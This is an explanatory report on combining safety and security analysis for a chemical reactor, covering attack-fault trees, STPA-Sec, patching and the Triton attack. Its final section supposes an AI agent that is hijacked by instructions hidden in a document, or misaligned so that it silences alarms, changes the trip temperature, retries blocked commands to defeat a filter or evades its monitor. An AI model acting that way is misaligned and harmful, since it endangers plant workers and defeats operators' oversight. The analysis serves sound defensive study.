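To analyse hazards together, the reactor's two teams need a method that covers both a corroded valve and a stolen password. Researchers have proposed dozens of joint methods, most of which add attacks to an established safety analysis.

### A tree with faults and attacks

A fault tree starts from an unwanted top event and works down to basic events, the leaves, which need no further explanation. Gates connect the levels. The event above an OR gate happens if any event below it happens, and the event above an AND gate happens only if all of them do. An attack tree works the same way, except that the top event is an attacker's goal and the leaves are steps towards it. To combine the two, an analyst looks for faults that an attack could cause and hangs an attack tree under each one. Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Safety and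 Security in Complex Systems*, call the result an attack-fault tree. A simple one for the reactor looks like this:

- The vessel bursts (AND)
  - The temperature runs high (OR)
    - H: the cooling fails by accident
    - X: an intruder controls the engineers' workstation and turns off the cooling
  - The feed keeps flowing (OR)
    - Both valves stick separately (AND)
      - V₁: the first valve sticks
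      - V₂: the second valve sticks
    - D: dirt fouls both valves
    - E: the sensors or the safety controller fail
    - T: an engineer has typed 280 instead of 180
    - An intruder changes the trip temperature (AND)
      - X: an intruder controls the engineers' workstation
      - K: an engineer has left the key on "program"

Under X, the team would add the ways an attacker could get onto the workstation, such as sending an infected email and then using a shared password, or infecting a laptop that a contractor plugs in. X appears twice because the workstation programs both controllers. *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021), a survey, notes that these diagrams are not strictly trees, because one event can feed several gates.

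A minimal cut set is a combination of leaves that is just enough to cause the top event. If people get hurt only when a fire breaks out behind a locked door, then {fire, locked door} is a minimal cut set, since neither event does harm alone. The reactor's tree has nine:

| Minimal cut set | What happens | Bursts a year |
|---|---|---|
| {H, V₁, V₂} | The cooling fails and both valves stick separately | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
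| {H, D} | The cooling fails and dirt has fouled both valves | 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| {H, E} | The cooling fails and so do the sensors or controller | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| {H, T} | The cooling fails and the trip temperature is mistyped | Unknown |
| {X, V₁, V₂}, {X, D}, {X, E}, {X, T} | An intruder turns off the cooling when the shutdown happens to be faulty | Unknown |
| {X, K} | An intruder turns off the cooling and disables the shutdown | Unknown |

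With only one valve, the first two rows would be a single set, {H, V}, at 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ bursts a year. The second valve replaces that set with two whose rates add up to 9.6 × 10⁻⁵. It also makes a stuck valve less likely to help an intruder who turns off the cooling. The other five sets, including {X, K}, don't change.

A mechanical temperature switch in the valves' power supply would instead add another leaf, "the switch sticks", to those five sets and leave the four valve sets unchanged. Even a switch that failed one time in ten would reduce the rate of {H, E} to 10⁻⁵ bursts a year, making dirt the largest accidental cause with a known rate.

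### Using the tree when attacks have no probabilities

Six of the nine sets have no rate, because nobody has measured how often engineers mistype the temperature, and engineers dispute whether anyone can estimate how often intruders will attack. So the team can't add up the last column. It can still see that {X, K} is the only set in which an intruder needs just one forgetful engineer, without any faulty equipment or old mistake in the program.

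The team can also assume that X has happened and compare the remaining leaves. At a random moment, there is about a one in 500 chance that wear or dirt has disabled the shutdown, and a one in 100 chance that the key is on "program", assuming engineers leave it there that often.

It may be even more useful to ask what would keep the vessel safe. *Querying Fault and Attack Trees* (2024) defines a minimal path set as a smallest set of leaves that guarantees the system keeps working as long as none of them happens. For the reactor, {V₁, D, E, T, K} is one. If the first valve moves freely, no dirt gets in, the electronics work, the trip temperature is right and the key is on "run", the vessel won't burst, whatever an intruder does at the workstation. None of these leaves is an attacker's action, so the owner can work on all of them without guessing how often somebody will attack. But the guarantee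 holds only if the tree is complete. It could fail if an intruder discovered how to reprogram the safety controller with the key on "run", because the tree has no leaf for that.

An ordinary AND gate also does not represent the order of events, which matters here because an intruder who turns off the cooling before changing the trip temperature will trigger the shutdown. Pekaric and colleagues use a "priority AND" gate, which requires the events to happen in a given sequence. Other versions of the tree also include defences, and *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) applies one to spacecraft.

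### Looking for unsafe commands with STPA

Analysts use STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to find commands that could be dangerous even when every part works. Its security extension, STPA-Sec, follows the same four steps but is used to find vulnerabilities instead of hazards, according to *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (Yu et al., 2021).

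The team starts with the loss (two deaths) and the main hazard (the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling can remove it). For STPA-Sec, the corresponding vulnerability is that an unauthorised person could cause this hazard. The constraint is the reverse of the hazard.

Next, the team draws the control structure, which shows what each person or controller commands and what feedback they get. The operators tell the process computer when to start the feed, and they see the temperature on their screen. The process computer adjusts the cooling. The safety controller reads its own sensors and can shut the feed valves. The engineers can change the programs in both controllers.

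In the third step, the team asks whether it could be dangerous not to give each command, to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.

| Command | Not given | Given | Wrong time | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut the feed valves (safety controller) | The temperature has passed 180 °C | – | The temperature has already passed 200 °C | The valves reopen while the vessel is still too hot |
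| Restart the feed (operators) | – | The vessel has gone cold | The cooling is not yet running | The feed continues although the liquid is not reacting |
| Change the trip temperature (engineers) | A new recipe needs a lower one | The engineer enters 280 | The reactor is running | The key stays on "program" afterwards |

Finally, the team looks for loss scenarios, which explain why somebody might give an unsafe command or why a correct command might not take effect. A stuck valve is an example of the second kind, so STPA covers broken parts too.

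### A burst that the tree left out

The second row of the table gives a way to burst the vessel that is missing from the tree. Suppose a false alarm has stopped the reactor for several hours, and the vessel has cooled to 90 °C. If the operators restart the feed, the liquid hardly reacts at first and collects in the vessel. As the vessel slowly warms, the accumulated liquid starts to react all at once. The safety controller shuts both valves at 180 °C, as specified, but enough liquid is already inside to take the temperature past 200 °C.

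The tree's top gate requires the feed to keep flowing. This assumption is sensible at 150 °C, because the liquid reacts as it arrives and the reaction dies down once the feed stops. Nobody questioned whether it held in a cold vessel, because the team was looking for ways the shutdown might fail, and in a cold vessel the shutdown works.

The accidental causes could include a restart procedure written for short stoppages, or a frozen screen that still shows the temperature from before the alarm. The malicious cause is an intruder who takes over the process computer and makes the screen show 150 °C. The key switch does not prevent this, because the intruder never touches the safety controller.

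This undermines the owner's choice of SL 2 for the control zone, which relied on the shutdown to protect the vessel. The owner could raise the zone to SL 3, but a better fix would be for the safety controller to keep the valves shut until its own sensors read, say, 130 °C or higher. That would protect against both the frozen screen and the intruder.

A chemist who knew about the danger could have included it in the tree, and the team should now add it. STPA's advantage is that it prompted the team to consider a cold restart, but it does not estimate how often one might happen. Yu et al. list this lack of evaluation as a limitation of the STPA family, since designers with limited resources have to decide which scenarios to prevent first.

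### Where STPA-Sec falls short

*Joint safety and security risk analysis in industrial cyber‐physical systems* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) summarises two main limitations of STPA-Sec that Schmittner and colleagues reported in 2016. The guidance for finding deliberate causes was difficult to apply. The control loop diagram contained no security elements, which made it hard to see the system as an attacker would. Yu et al. add that the same 2016 study reported that STPA-Sec leaves out both data exchanges not directly connected to controlling the process and properties such as confidentiality. At the reactor, a rival who copies the product recipe sends no unsafe command, so the analysis could easily overlook the theft.

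Schmittner and colleagues responded by agreeing on common definitions for safety and security terms and adding attacks to the control-loop diagram. *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA* (Torkildson, Li and Johnsen, 2019) gives examples of the resulting guide words, such as "tampered feedback" and "intentional congestion of feedback path". The first would direct the reactor's team to the false 150 °C reading on the screen.

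STPA-SafeSec (2017) links each part of the abstract control structure to real components. For example, the team could trace the command "restart the feed" through the operators' screen, a network cable and the process computer, and look for weaknesses in each.

Yu et al. went further and replaced the control structure with a map of data flows. They compared their version, STPA-DFSec, with STPA-Sec on a system that unlocks a car from a smartphone. One STPA-Sec scenario, in which an attacker modifies the phone's software, corresponded to three more specific STPA-DFSec scenarios: the software skips the encryption but reports success, it uses a forged key, or it runs an altered algorithm. But one STPA-DFSec scenario could correspond to several STPA-Sec scenarios, because registering, logging in and locking the door all use the same functions. Yu et al. recommend STPA-DFSec for people who design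 the technical structure, and STPA-Sec for people who decide what the system should do.

### Adding attacks to a list of component failures

FMVEA (Failure Mode, Vulnerabilities and Effects Analysis) extends a method in which engineers list each component, the ways it can fail, and the effects. For an attack, they also record the vulnerability, who might use it, what that person would make the component do, and how likely this is. A row for the safety controller might record that it accepts any program while the key is on "program", that an intruder with a stolen login could change the trip temperature to 280, that the valves would then stay open, and that the likelihood is 2 out of 5. Engineers using FMVEA look for such attacks with STRIDE, Microsoft's checklist of threats such as impersonation and tampering.

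Safety engineers already know the layout, and different people can fill in the rows for different components. But Yu et al. point out that methods organised by component do not consider how components interact. Someone checking the reactor's parts one by one would probably miss the cold restart, because every part does its job.

### Lowering the SIL when security is weak

Kosmowski, Śliwiński and Piesik (2019), in *Integrated Funcional Safety and Cybersecurity. Analysis Method for Smart Manufacturing Systems*, combine the results of the safety and security assessments and leave the search for causes to other methods. They let poor security limit the SIL that a safety function may claim. First, they take a weighted average of the zone's seven security levels:

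security index = Σᵢ wᵢ × SLᵢ

SLᵢ is the level achieved for foundational requirement i, and wᵢ is its importance as a share of the total, according to experts. The index and the amount of spare hardware then determine the highest SIL allowed:

| Security index | No spare device | One spare device |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.5 | None | SIL 1 |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 2.5 to 3.5 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
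| 3.5 to 4.0 | SIL 3 | SIL 3 |

The test case for this approach was a door lock that keeps people away from moving rollers in a tyre-cord factory. The hardware was reliable enough for performance level e, the highest grade in a machinery standard. The security levels averaged only 2.43, which limited the lock to level d. The factory needed level d, so the lock still passed.

If the reactor's safety zone achieved its target of (3, 3, 3, 1, 3, 2, 3), the average with equal weights would be 2.57. The plant has only one safety controller, so the limit would be SIL 2, which is just enough. If the level for restricted data flow dropped from 3 to 2, the average would fall to 2.43 and the limit to SIL 1.

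An average is a poor measure of security, however, because an attacker needs only one weak point. Suppose a zone has level 4 for everything except use control, where it has level 1. Its average of 3.57 puts it in the top band, even though it has only basic protection against the wrong person changing the trip temperature. The owner could also offset a weaker firewall in the average by encrypting the product recipe, which would do nothing to protect the vessel. Giving use control more weight and confidentiality less would help, but only if the experts guessed correctly what an attacker would do. The method is a reasonable warning that good valves don't justify a high SIL on an open network, but the exact limits are hard to defend because SIL and SL have no common unit.

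| Method | Takes in | Produces | Omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-fault tree | A top event, the design, and any known failure rates | Cut sets, path sets and the rates of accidental sets | Causes nobody thought to draw |
| STPA and STPA-Sec | Losses and a control structure | Unsafe commands, their causes, and constraints | Frequencies, rankings, and data not used for control |
| FMVEA | Components, failure modes and threats | The effects of each failure or attack, with a likelihood | Many interactions between working components |
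| Kosmowski and colleagues' method | Hardware reliability and seven security levels | A limit on the SIL | How an attack would actually happen |

For the reactor, STPA with the added security guide words is a good first step, followed by a tree for the few scenarios that could kill somebody.

### Evidence that joint methods work

Kavallieratos, Katsikas and Gkioulos (2020), in *Cybersecurity and Safety Co-Engineering of Cyberphysical Systems*, reviewed 68 co-engineering methods, nine of which no earlier survey had covered. They found six earlier surveys. Only one was systematic, and it had only seven methods in common with the others, so researchers had not agreed on which methods were worth reviewing.

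Sun and colleagues compared 19 methods on 12 criteria, such as whether a method uses diagrams or produces numbers. By their classification, 15 of the 19 rely entirely on experts' experience, so two teams using the same method may get different results. The criteria do not include whether a method finds more real problems than the others. In their discussion, they criticise one method for lacking thorough evaluation and another for having only one case study, and they call for comparative experiments.

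They do cite one comparison, which found that STPA-based methods and UFoI-E, a method for finding uncontrolled flows of energy and information, were about equally complete and took similar effort. Both are joint methods, so the reactor's owner cannot use the comparison to decide whether to adopt a joint method at all.

Torkildson and colleagues came closer to a test. They had already analysed a three-metre model of an autonomous ship with STPA and STPA-Sec, and then tried adding five kinds of threat modelling:

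| Added to STPA-Sec | New threats or vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Data-flow diagrams | 5 |
| Misuse cases (stories of how somebody could abuse the system) | 2 |
| Attack trees | 1 |
| Business process diagrams | 1 |
| A model of social interactions | 0 |

The data-flow diagrams mostly revealed missing encryption. When Torkildson and colleagues did the security analysis before the safety analysis, they also identified more communication links that needed protection, and a break-in on any of these could lead to an unsafe command. But they were studying the same ship for a second time, so they may have found some of these problems because they knew it better. They also found the new threats with ordinary security techniques, which a separate security team would probably have used.

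Pekaric and colleagues (2026) tested SAFT-GT, a set of programs that builds attack-fault trees semi-automatically, on a small four-rotor drone. The drone receives its route over Wi-Fi and could fly into somebody if it lost its control messages. Engineers first draw the fault trees by hand. SAFT-GT then lists the drone's software, searches a public database of about 272,400 known vulnerabilities, and attaches attack trees where they fit. It found 77 relevant vulnerabilities, and the fault tree for injury to a person grew from 33 nodes to 1,845. The whole process took about 15 minutes, which is fast enough to repeat whenever the software changes. However, some of the vulnerabilities came from a text search that is prone to false matches.

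SAFT-GT calculates an average time to failure from a published estimate of the chance that somebody will exploit each vulnerability. It treats the estimate as the chance of exploitation within 30 days, so an estimate of 5% gives an average time of 585 days. Pekaric and colleagues acknowledge that experts have not agreed on how to combine such figures with random failures, and they recommend using the results only to compare versions of the same system.

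They also presented SAFT-GT to seven experts in a two-hour workshop. One rated the overall approach applicable and six were neutral. Two rated it "very relevant", four "relevant" and one "neutral". Five were neutral on the relevance of combining the trees in practice. All seven were researchers, most knew more about safety than security, and none had used the programs. The study is good evidence that a computer can build large joint trees quickly, but it did not compare them with separate fault and attack trees or check whether they predicted real failures.

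These studies support including attacks in the hazard analysis, as the 2018 machinery case study did, and using security techniques alongside STPA-Sec. They don't show that a joint analysis finds more problems than two competent teams that exchange their results, because none of them compared the two arrangements. Researchers could test this without waiting for real attacks. They could hide 20 known flaws in the design of a plant like the reactor, give several joint teams and several pairs of separate teams the same number of hours to examine it, and count the flaws each group finds.

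## Settling conflicts and keeping protection valid in operation

Even if the two teams analyse the reactor together, some of their requirements will clash, and the plant will keep changing after they have approved it. In *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, Menon and Vidalis list likely clashes at each stage of a system's life. At the design stage, for example, safety engineers like several different backup components, while security specialists worry that each extra supplier gives an attacker another way in. During an incident, security staff may let an attack run to study it, but safety engineers have to stop any harm at once. Engineers need to check which of these clashes occur in their plant.

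Menon and Vidalis propose resolving conflicts between safety and security through defence in depth, which means overlapping protections so that one failure does not defeat them all. The team settles a conflict in favour of safety or security, then adds a layer of protection for the other to cover the weakness this creates. They left a case study to future work, so the proposal is supported only by argument. The added layer must also be independent of the existing protections, because a second lock that opens on the same signal as the first adds no protection.

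British law offers some guidance when safety and security conflict. A company must reduce safety risks to as low as reasonably practicable, whereas security measures need only be "appropriate and proportionate" and depend on how much risk the organisation will accept. The reactor's owner may accept the risk that a rival copies the recipe, but should treat an intrusion that could burst the vessel like any other lethal hazard.

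### A door that must open in a fire

Suppose the room that houses the safety controller has an electric lock. If the lock releases whenever the fire alarm sounds, people inside can escape, but an intruder can get in by setting off the alarm. If the door stays locked, someone inside may die in a fire. The owner can avoid this choice by fitting a door that stays locked from the outside but always opens from the inside with a push bar, because only people leaving need free passage. Firefighters can have their own key.

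An intruder could still slip in as somebody leaves. A locked cabinet around the controller and an alarm on the door add layers of protection without slowing anyone's escape.

### Stopping the reactor without a password

An operator who sees the pressure climbing should be able to stop the feed without remembering a password. The owner can install a button, wired into the valves' power supply, that anyone can press. This is better than removing logins from the operators' screens or giving each shift a shared emergency password, which everyone at the plant would soon know. Whether a command needs a login should depend on the worst it can do in the wrong hands. The button needs no login because it can only stop the feed, but restarting the feed or changing the trip temperature should require one because either can kill people.

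An angry employee can now stop production at will. Stopping also carries some risk because a cold restart is dangerous, so the button is acceptable only if the safety controller enforces the 130 °C minimum before the feed resumes.

Some systems have no command that is safe for everyone to use. A hospital's drug cabinet might have an emergency override that opens it immediately, records who used it and prompts a review. The record and review discourage misuse by staff, but do little against a thief who will be gone before the review happens.

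### Encryption, scanning and the time to react

Safety engineers plan for the longest time a computer could take, because a good average doesn't help when one message arrives too late. Some security defences add random delays so that an attacker cannot work out a key by timing the calculation. StJohn-Green and Wetherill (2019), in *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe*, warn that security measures common in offices may slow industrial equipment unacceptably. According to Menon and Vidalis, safety engineers also want encryption only where its benefit justifies the added complexity, while security specialists encourage it for all sensitive data.

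The decision depends on how the worst delay compares with the time available. If the reactor heats by at most 4 °C a minute once the cooling fails, it takes at least five minutes to go from 180 °C to 200 °C, and the valves need only a few seconds of that. The 0.36 milliseconds that cryptography added in Beuster and colleagues' wireless test would not matter, but a virus scan that froze the controller for ten minutes could be fatal.

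The reactor's engineers can put cryptographic checks on program changes, which have no deadline, and leave the direct wires to the sensors and valves unencrypted. They can run virus scans on the workstation and inspect a copy of the network traffic, neither of which delays the controller. Where timing attacks are a concern, a programmer can often make the cryptographic calculation take the same time regardless of the key, which suits both the safety and security teams.

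An attacker who reaches the sensor wires can still send false readings, so the wires need physical protection. Malware already inside the controller might produce no suspicious traffic. Engineers can look for it by comparing the controller's program with an approved copy, although a compromised controller could send back a false version of its program.

### A patch against a safety approval

A safety approval covers one version of the software. Security specialists want to change the software whenever somebody finds a flaw, and safety engineers have to revalidate it each time. Menon and Vidalis note that even updating an allow list, which specifies what a system will accept, requires an impact assessment.

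Suppose the supplier discovers that an intruder can reprogram the reactor's safety controller even with the key on "run", and issues a patch. Installing it hastily could damage the shutdown, and Walkington and Sugavanam warn that patches can harm a control system's performance. But once the patch is out, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

The engineers first find out what the patch changes. If it changes only how the controller handles network messages, they may be able to show that it does not affect the trip logic, its timing or its self-checks. If the supplier has rewritten code that the whole controller uses, they will have to re-examine much more. They also check that the supplier's certificate covers the new version.

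Next, they install the patch on a spare controller and run regression tests, including the 1,200 simulated emergencies. They measure the longest response time again and confirm that both valves shut when the power fails. A security tester repeats the original attack to see whether the patch stops it.

The plant needs interim protection while this goes on. The reactor's owner can unplug the safety controller from the network, because the shutdown works without the network. Operators then lose the controller's readings on their screens, and to change its program, engineers have to connect a computer they have checked directly to the controller. A plant whose shutdown depends on the network would have to rely on a stricter firewall or stop production.

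For re-approval, someone independent of the project reviews the analysis and test results, and the team updates the safety case to name the new version. The engineers then stop the reactor, verify that the patch is genuine, install it and test the real valves before restarting. They keep the old version in case the new one fails, but going back to it would bring back the flaw, so they must be ready to unplug the controller again.

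The owner can compare the risks of hurrying and waiting. Suppose an untested patch has a 1% chance of disabling the shutdown, and nobody would notice until the next annual test, a year away. The temperature runs high 0.1 times a year, so installing the patch immediately adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³ expected bursts. If testing and review reduce the 1% to 0.1%, they prevent 9 × 10⁻⁴ of these. With a for the number of successful attacks a year through the open flaw, and t for the wait in years, waiting is safer only if:

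a × t < 9 × 10⁻⁴

| Wait before installing | Waiting is safer if attacks succeed less often than | The same, if interim protection stops nine attacks in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks, for tests and review | Once in 64 years | Once in 6.4 years |
| Six months, until the next planned stop | Once in 560 years | Once in 56 years |

The last column gives the rate of attacks that would succeed without interim protection. Nobody can measure this rate, but the owner only has to judge whether it is above or below the threshold. The table also shows the drawback of waiting for the planned stop. If the tests take three weeks, waiting the remaining five months avoids interrupting production but doesn't make the patch any safer.

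Suppliers can make patching easier by separating the network software from the trip logic. Each part can then have its own safety case, and patching one need not reopen the safety case for the other. But as Menon and Vidalis point out, separate safety cases are valid only if the parts cannot interfere with each other, which the supplier has to demonstrate.

### The Triton attack

In 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia. They used malware, now known as Triton, that they had tailored to Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers.

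Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* describes the route alleged in a later US indictment. The intruders entered the company's office network in May 2017, though another account says they had been there since 2014. They moved to a server that stored plant records, and from there to an engineering workstation connected to the safety controllers. Some controllers would accept new code only after somebody turned a physical key to "program", but on others the key was already in that position. The reactor's fault tree contains the same combination of a compromised workstation and a key left in "program".

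On a Saturday evening in June, an early version of the malware triggered a shutdown within minutes. Engineers looked for a mechanical or engineering fault and did no cybersecurity analysis, according to CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019). Accounts of Schneider's part differ. E&E News reported that the company's specialists ran tests at the plant. In Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019), Schneider replied that it was not on site and that the plant had sent it the processors. Disconnecting them from power had cleared their memory, so Schneider could check only whether they worked. The processors worked, and the plant put them back into service while the intruders were still in its network.

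The second shutdown came on the evening of 4 August, according to E&E News. The control-room engineers saw nothing unusual on their screens or in the plant. This time the malware had reached six controllers, some of which protected equipment for burning fuel and recovering sulphur. Investigators feared an explosion or a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide.

The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that the intruders wanted the safety systems to stop protecting the refinery while appearing to work normally. Instead, the malware caused a fault, and the controllers responded by putting the plant into a safe state, probably against the intruders' wishes. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) attributes the shutdown to a failed check of the controller's code, while StJohn-Green and Wetherill mention the integrity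 checks in the controller's triple-redundant design.

Investigators found the attack tools on an engineering workstation, along with unrelated malware that had been at the plant for years. They also discovered that the attackers had used a previously unknown flaw in the controller. When the plant changed its passwords and added login codes sent by text message, the attackers intercepted the codes. The August outage lasted more than a week.

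The security company FireEye linked the attack to a government research institute in Moscow. The United States later charged one of the institute's employees, Evgeny Gladkikh, but the charges remain allegations. The FBI warned in *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) that the institute was still targeting the energy industry.

### Which assumptions failed

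The safety engineers' practice of designing equipment to fail safe probably saved the plant. Redundancy also helped more against an attacker than one might expect, because the controller's internal checks caught the malware's mistakes. But Julian Gutmanis, who investigated the August shutdown, said the plant "got lucky". Better malware might have passed those checks and stayed in place until a real emergency.

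According to StJohn-Green and Wetherill, ordinary reliability calculations assume that the system changes little over time, that its components fail independently and at random, and that its users are honest. None of these assumptions held at Petro Rabigh. The intruders used an engineer's workstation to put malware on six controllers, and all six shut down for the same reason.

The June investigation failed for a related reason. Engineers checked whether the controller worked, as they would with a worn part, but not whether someone had altered it. They also lost the evidence when they cut the power. At the reactor, the engineers can make the vessel safe by cutting power to the valves while leaving the safety controller on. They should then disconnect the controller from the network and copy its memory before anyone resets it. They should make the vessel safe first because, as Menon and Vidalis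 warn, isolating a compromised component immediately can be dangerous if the rest of the plant depends on it.

The security measures had the opposite problem, because their design looked sound but they did not work in practice. Gutmanis found that the plant's design was secure but the boundary between its office and plant networks was badly configured. The keys would have blocked the malware if somebody had turned them back. Phil Neray of the security company CyberX blamed unclear responsibility, since neither the office nor the plant network staff clearly had the job of checking that the protections worked.

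### What changed after Triton

ICS-CERT, the US government's industrial security team, passed on Schneider's advice to owners in *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018). Schneider advised them to keep safety controllers on isolated networks and in locked cabinets, and not to connect the engineering workstation to any other network. It also told them never to leave the controller's key in the "program" position, and to have operators' screens show an alarm whenever it is there. Most of this advice was already in the product's documentation, so better manuals alone would not have prevented the attack. The alarm is the most useful measure because it does not depend on somebody remembering the key.

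Some recommended designs had put safety controllers on the same network as the control systems they protect. After the Triton attack, according to StJohn-Green and Wetherill, at least one supplier advised owners not to leave safety controllers permanently connected. IEC 61511 had already made a security assessment compulsory in 2016.

In May 2018, Schneider also released an improved version of the product that complied with IEC 62443 and that the inspection company TÜV Rheinland had certified for functions up to SIL 3 (Schneider Electric, 2018). Owners who upgraded therefore got a new safety approval together with the security improvements. But *Triconex Models 3009/3009X MP, 4351B/4352B/4355X TCM, and 4610X UCM* (Schneider Electric, 2021) reported that modules for that version and several later ones had vulnerabilities that could let an attacker force a module to reset. Owners of the improved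 controllers had to start assessing patches again.

### The 2026 warning about Siemens controllers

Triton's makers needed detailed knowledge of one controller. In August 2026, five American agencies warned that AI was greatly reducing the expertise and time needed to develop such attack tools. Their joint advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, 2026, AA26-231A), concerns a widely used family of industrial controllers, including models made for safety functions. Unnamed attackers, whose main targets included chemical plants, were searching the internet for poorly protected American controllers and using AI to write attack programs disguised as monitoring software.

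The agencies judged that the attackers were mostly studying their targets and preparing for later disruption. They listed tampering with emergency shutdowns as a possible result, but reported no case of it. FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a separate joint advisory that the agencies updated in July, describes other attackers who had already altered controllers' project files and the data on operators' screens. A few victims suffered operational disruption and financial losses.

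For the Siemens controllers, the agencies recommend installing critical patches as soon as possible, but testing every update in a development environment first. They also tell owners to take controllers off the internet, compare their software with a trusted backup, and look for changes that no work order explains. Disconnecting a controller is usually much quicker than re-approving its software, so an owner can disconnect it first. Faster attack development makes long waits to patch harder to justify. An owner who used to expect a successful attack less than once in 560 years might no longer be willing to wait six months for a planned stop.

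### When to reopen the analyses

StJohn-Green and Wetherill argue that a calendar should not determine when a plant reassesses its security, because the risk can change suddenly when somebody discovers a flaw. The plant needs people who can recognise that an assessment is out of date. At the reactor, the two teams could agree on these triggers:

| Event | Reopen | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Valves stick more often than expected, or both stick together | Safety | The failure rate and the share of common-cause failures |
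| Cooling faults make the temperature run high more than once in ten years | Safety | Whether the shutdown still meets its target |
| Somebody publishes a flaw or a working attack for the plant's equipment | Security | Whether the zone still resists an SL 3 attacker |
| A government warns of attacks on similar plants | Security | The threat model |
| The owner announces redundancies | Security | Who still has passwords and keys |
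| The chemists want a new recipe | Both | The worst possible harm and the trip temperature |
| The supplier issues a patch, or engineers change a firewall rule | Both | Effects on the shutdown and on its protection |
| A contractor asks for remote access | Both | Which commands the new connection allows |
| Staff find malware or a stolen login, even in the office | Both | How far the intruder got, and whether the controllers still run the approved programs |
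| Somebody finds the key on "program" with no work order | Both | Whether anyone has changed the controller's program |
| The shutdown acts, or fails to act, for no known reason | Both | Equipment faults and attacks, before anyone restarts the reactor |

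## Deciding whether an AI system is a faulty component or an opponent

At the reactor, equipment fails and people attack. An AI system may not fit that division. Suppose the owner installs an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to run commands as well as answer questions. It reads the plant's logs, adjusts the process computer and tries to keep production high. The agent could help to burst the vessel in four ways:

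| Case | What happens at the reactor | Who intends harm |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The agent misreads a recipe and advises an engineer to set the trip temperature to 280 | Nobody |
| Attack | An outsider hides a command in a supplier's document, and the agent obeys it | The outsider |
| Misuse | An angry employee gets the agent to write a program that holds the valves open | The employee |
| Misalignment | Training has left the agent with the aim of avoiding stoppages at any cost, so it silences the key-switch alarm and changes the trip temperature | No person |

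Misalignment means that a system pursues a different aim from the one its developers intended.

### How the industrial categories fit

An AI model's error is a systematic fault. Developers train a model by having a computer adjust billions of numbers until the model's output scores well. Every copy of the finished model contains the same numbers, and they don't wear out. The output can still vary, because most models choose their words partly at random, so an agent might misread one recipe in 50 without anyone being able to predict which. A fresh copy would do no better, and a second copy is a poor check on the first. If half of the misreadings come from wording that confuses both copies, both will misread about one recipe in 100, compared with one in 2,500 if their errors were independent.

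IEC 62443 covers the attack fairly well. The supplier's document is an unguarded conduit into the control zone, and the agent has a vulnerability because it can't reliably distinguish information from instructions. Misuse resembles an insider threat, since the employee has permission to use the agent.

Misalignment belongs in two categories. It originates as a systematic fault, because a flaw in the specification or the training causes it. In operation, though, a misaligned agent may respond to defences as an attacker does. If an engineer installs an alarm, a mistyped 280 stays the same, but an agent that reads the plant's logs can learn about the alarm and look for a way around it. The nearest security category is the malicious insider, who already has a login and knows the plant.

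A threat model for the agent would be hard to complete, because the owner can list the agent's access and test its skill but can't be sure of its purpose. Ladkin's way of grading obstacles would still work, because it depends only on what stands between the agent and the trip temperature, not on the agent's motive.

The category affects how much protection a check provides. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of dangerous commands. If the agent issues one by mistake, there is a 1% chance that it gets through. If the agent responds to each refusal by trying a different command, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is:

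1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

This assumes that the filter's mistakes are independent. An agent that can work out what the filter misses will need fewer attempts. The owner can bring the chance back to 1% by suspending the agent after its first blocked command, but that would be an excessive reaction to an ordinary error.

### Where two frameworks put misalignment

Qi and colleagues distinguish AI safety from AI security by what each protects, the threat model, whether researchers calculate expected harm or look for the worst case, and how institutions govern the risk. In their scheme, safety includes reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way that nobody intended. Their example is a robot that should remove mess but disables its own vision so that it finds none. Safety also includes agents that resist shutdown or seek power, risks they called speculative in 2024. Security deals with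 malicious outsiders, who might steal private training data, plant false examples in it, or flood a system with requests.

Preventing misuse involves both safety and security. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, which is safety work, and security researchers protect the refusal from people who try to bypass it. Critics point out that a jailbreak, an input that defeats the refusal, may produce only naive instructions for building a bomb. Qi and colleagues answer that the refusal is still worth protecting because the possible harm will grow as models improve.

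Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety from security by intent and illustrate this with a message from Alice to Bob. A checksum protects the message only against accidental changes, as with the turbine commands in Ladkin's example, so Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key to protect it against deliberate ones. Lin and colleagues class misaligned objectives as a safety problem, alongside software bugs and specification errors. They list hackers, criminal organisations, state-sponsored groups and malicious insiders as the adversaries in security.

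A misaligned agent would be more like Alice sending a false message. The checksum would be right, and so would the secret code, because Alice has the key. At the reactor, the agent's commands would likewise arrive intact from an authorised account.

Both frameworks therefore assign misalignment to safety, which is right about its origin. But Qi and colleagues note that safety researchers have mostly studied situations without an adversary, although this is changing. At the plant, a safety team might test the agent only on ordinary tasks while a security team watches for intruders, and neither would check whether the agent evades its monitor. Funding can follow the same boundary. Qi and colleagues cite an American research programme on safe learning systems that excludes work on securing them against adversaries. A reviewer's reading of "adversaries" could determine whether the programme would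 fund a study of agents that evade monitors.

The boundary may also matter in court. Qi and colleagues suggest that American law might not treat a developer as the cause of harm if users defeat the developer's well-designed safeguards. There is no such user to blame when a model defeats its own safeguards.

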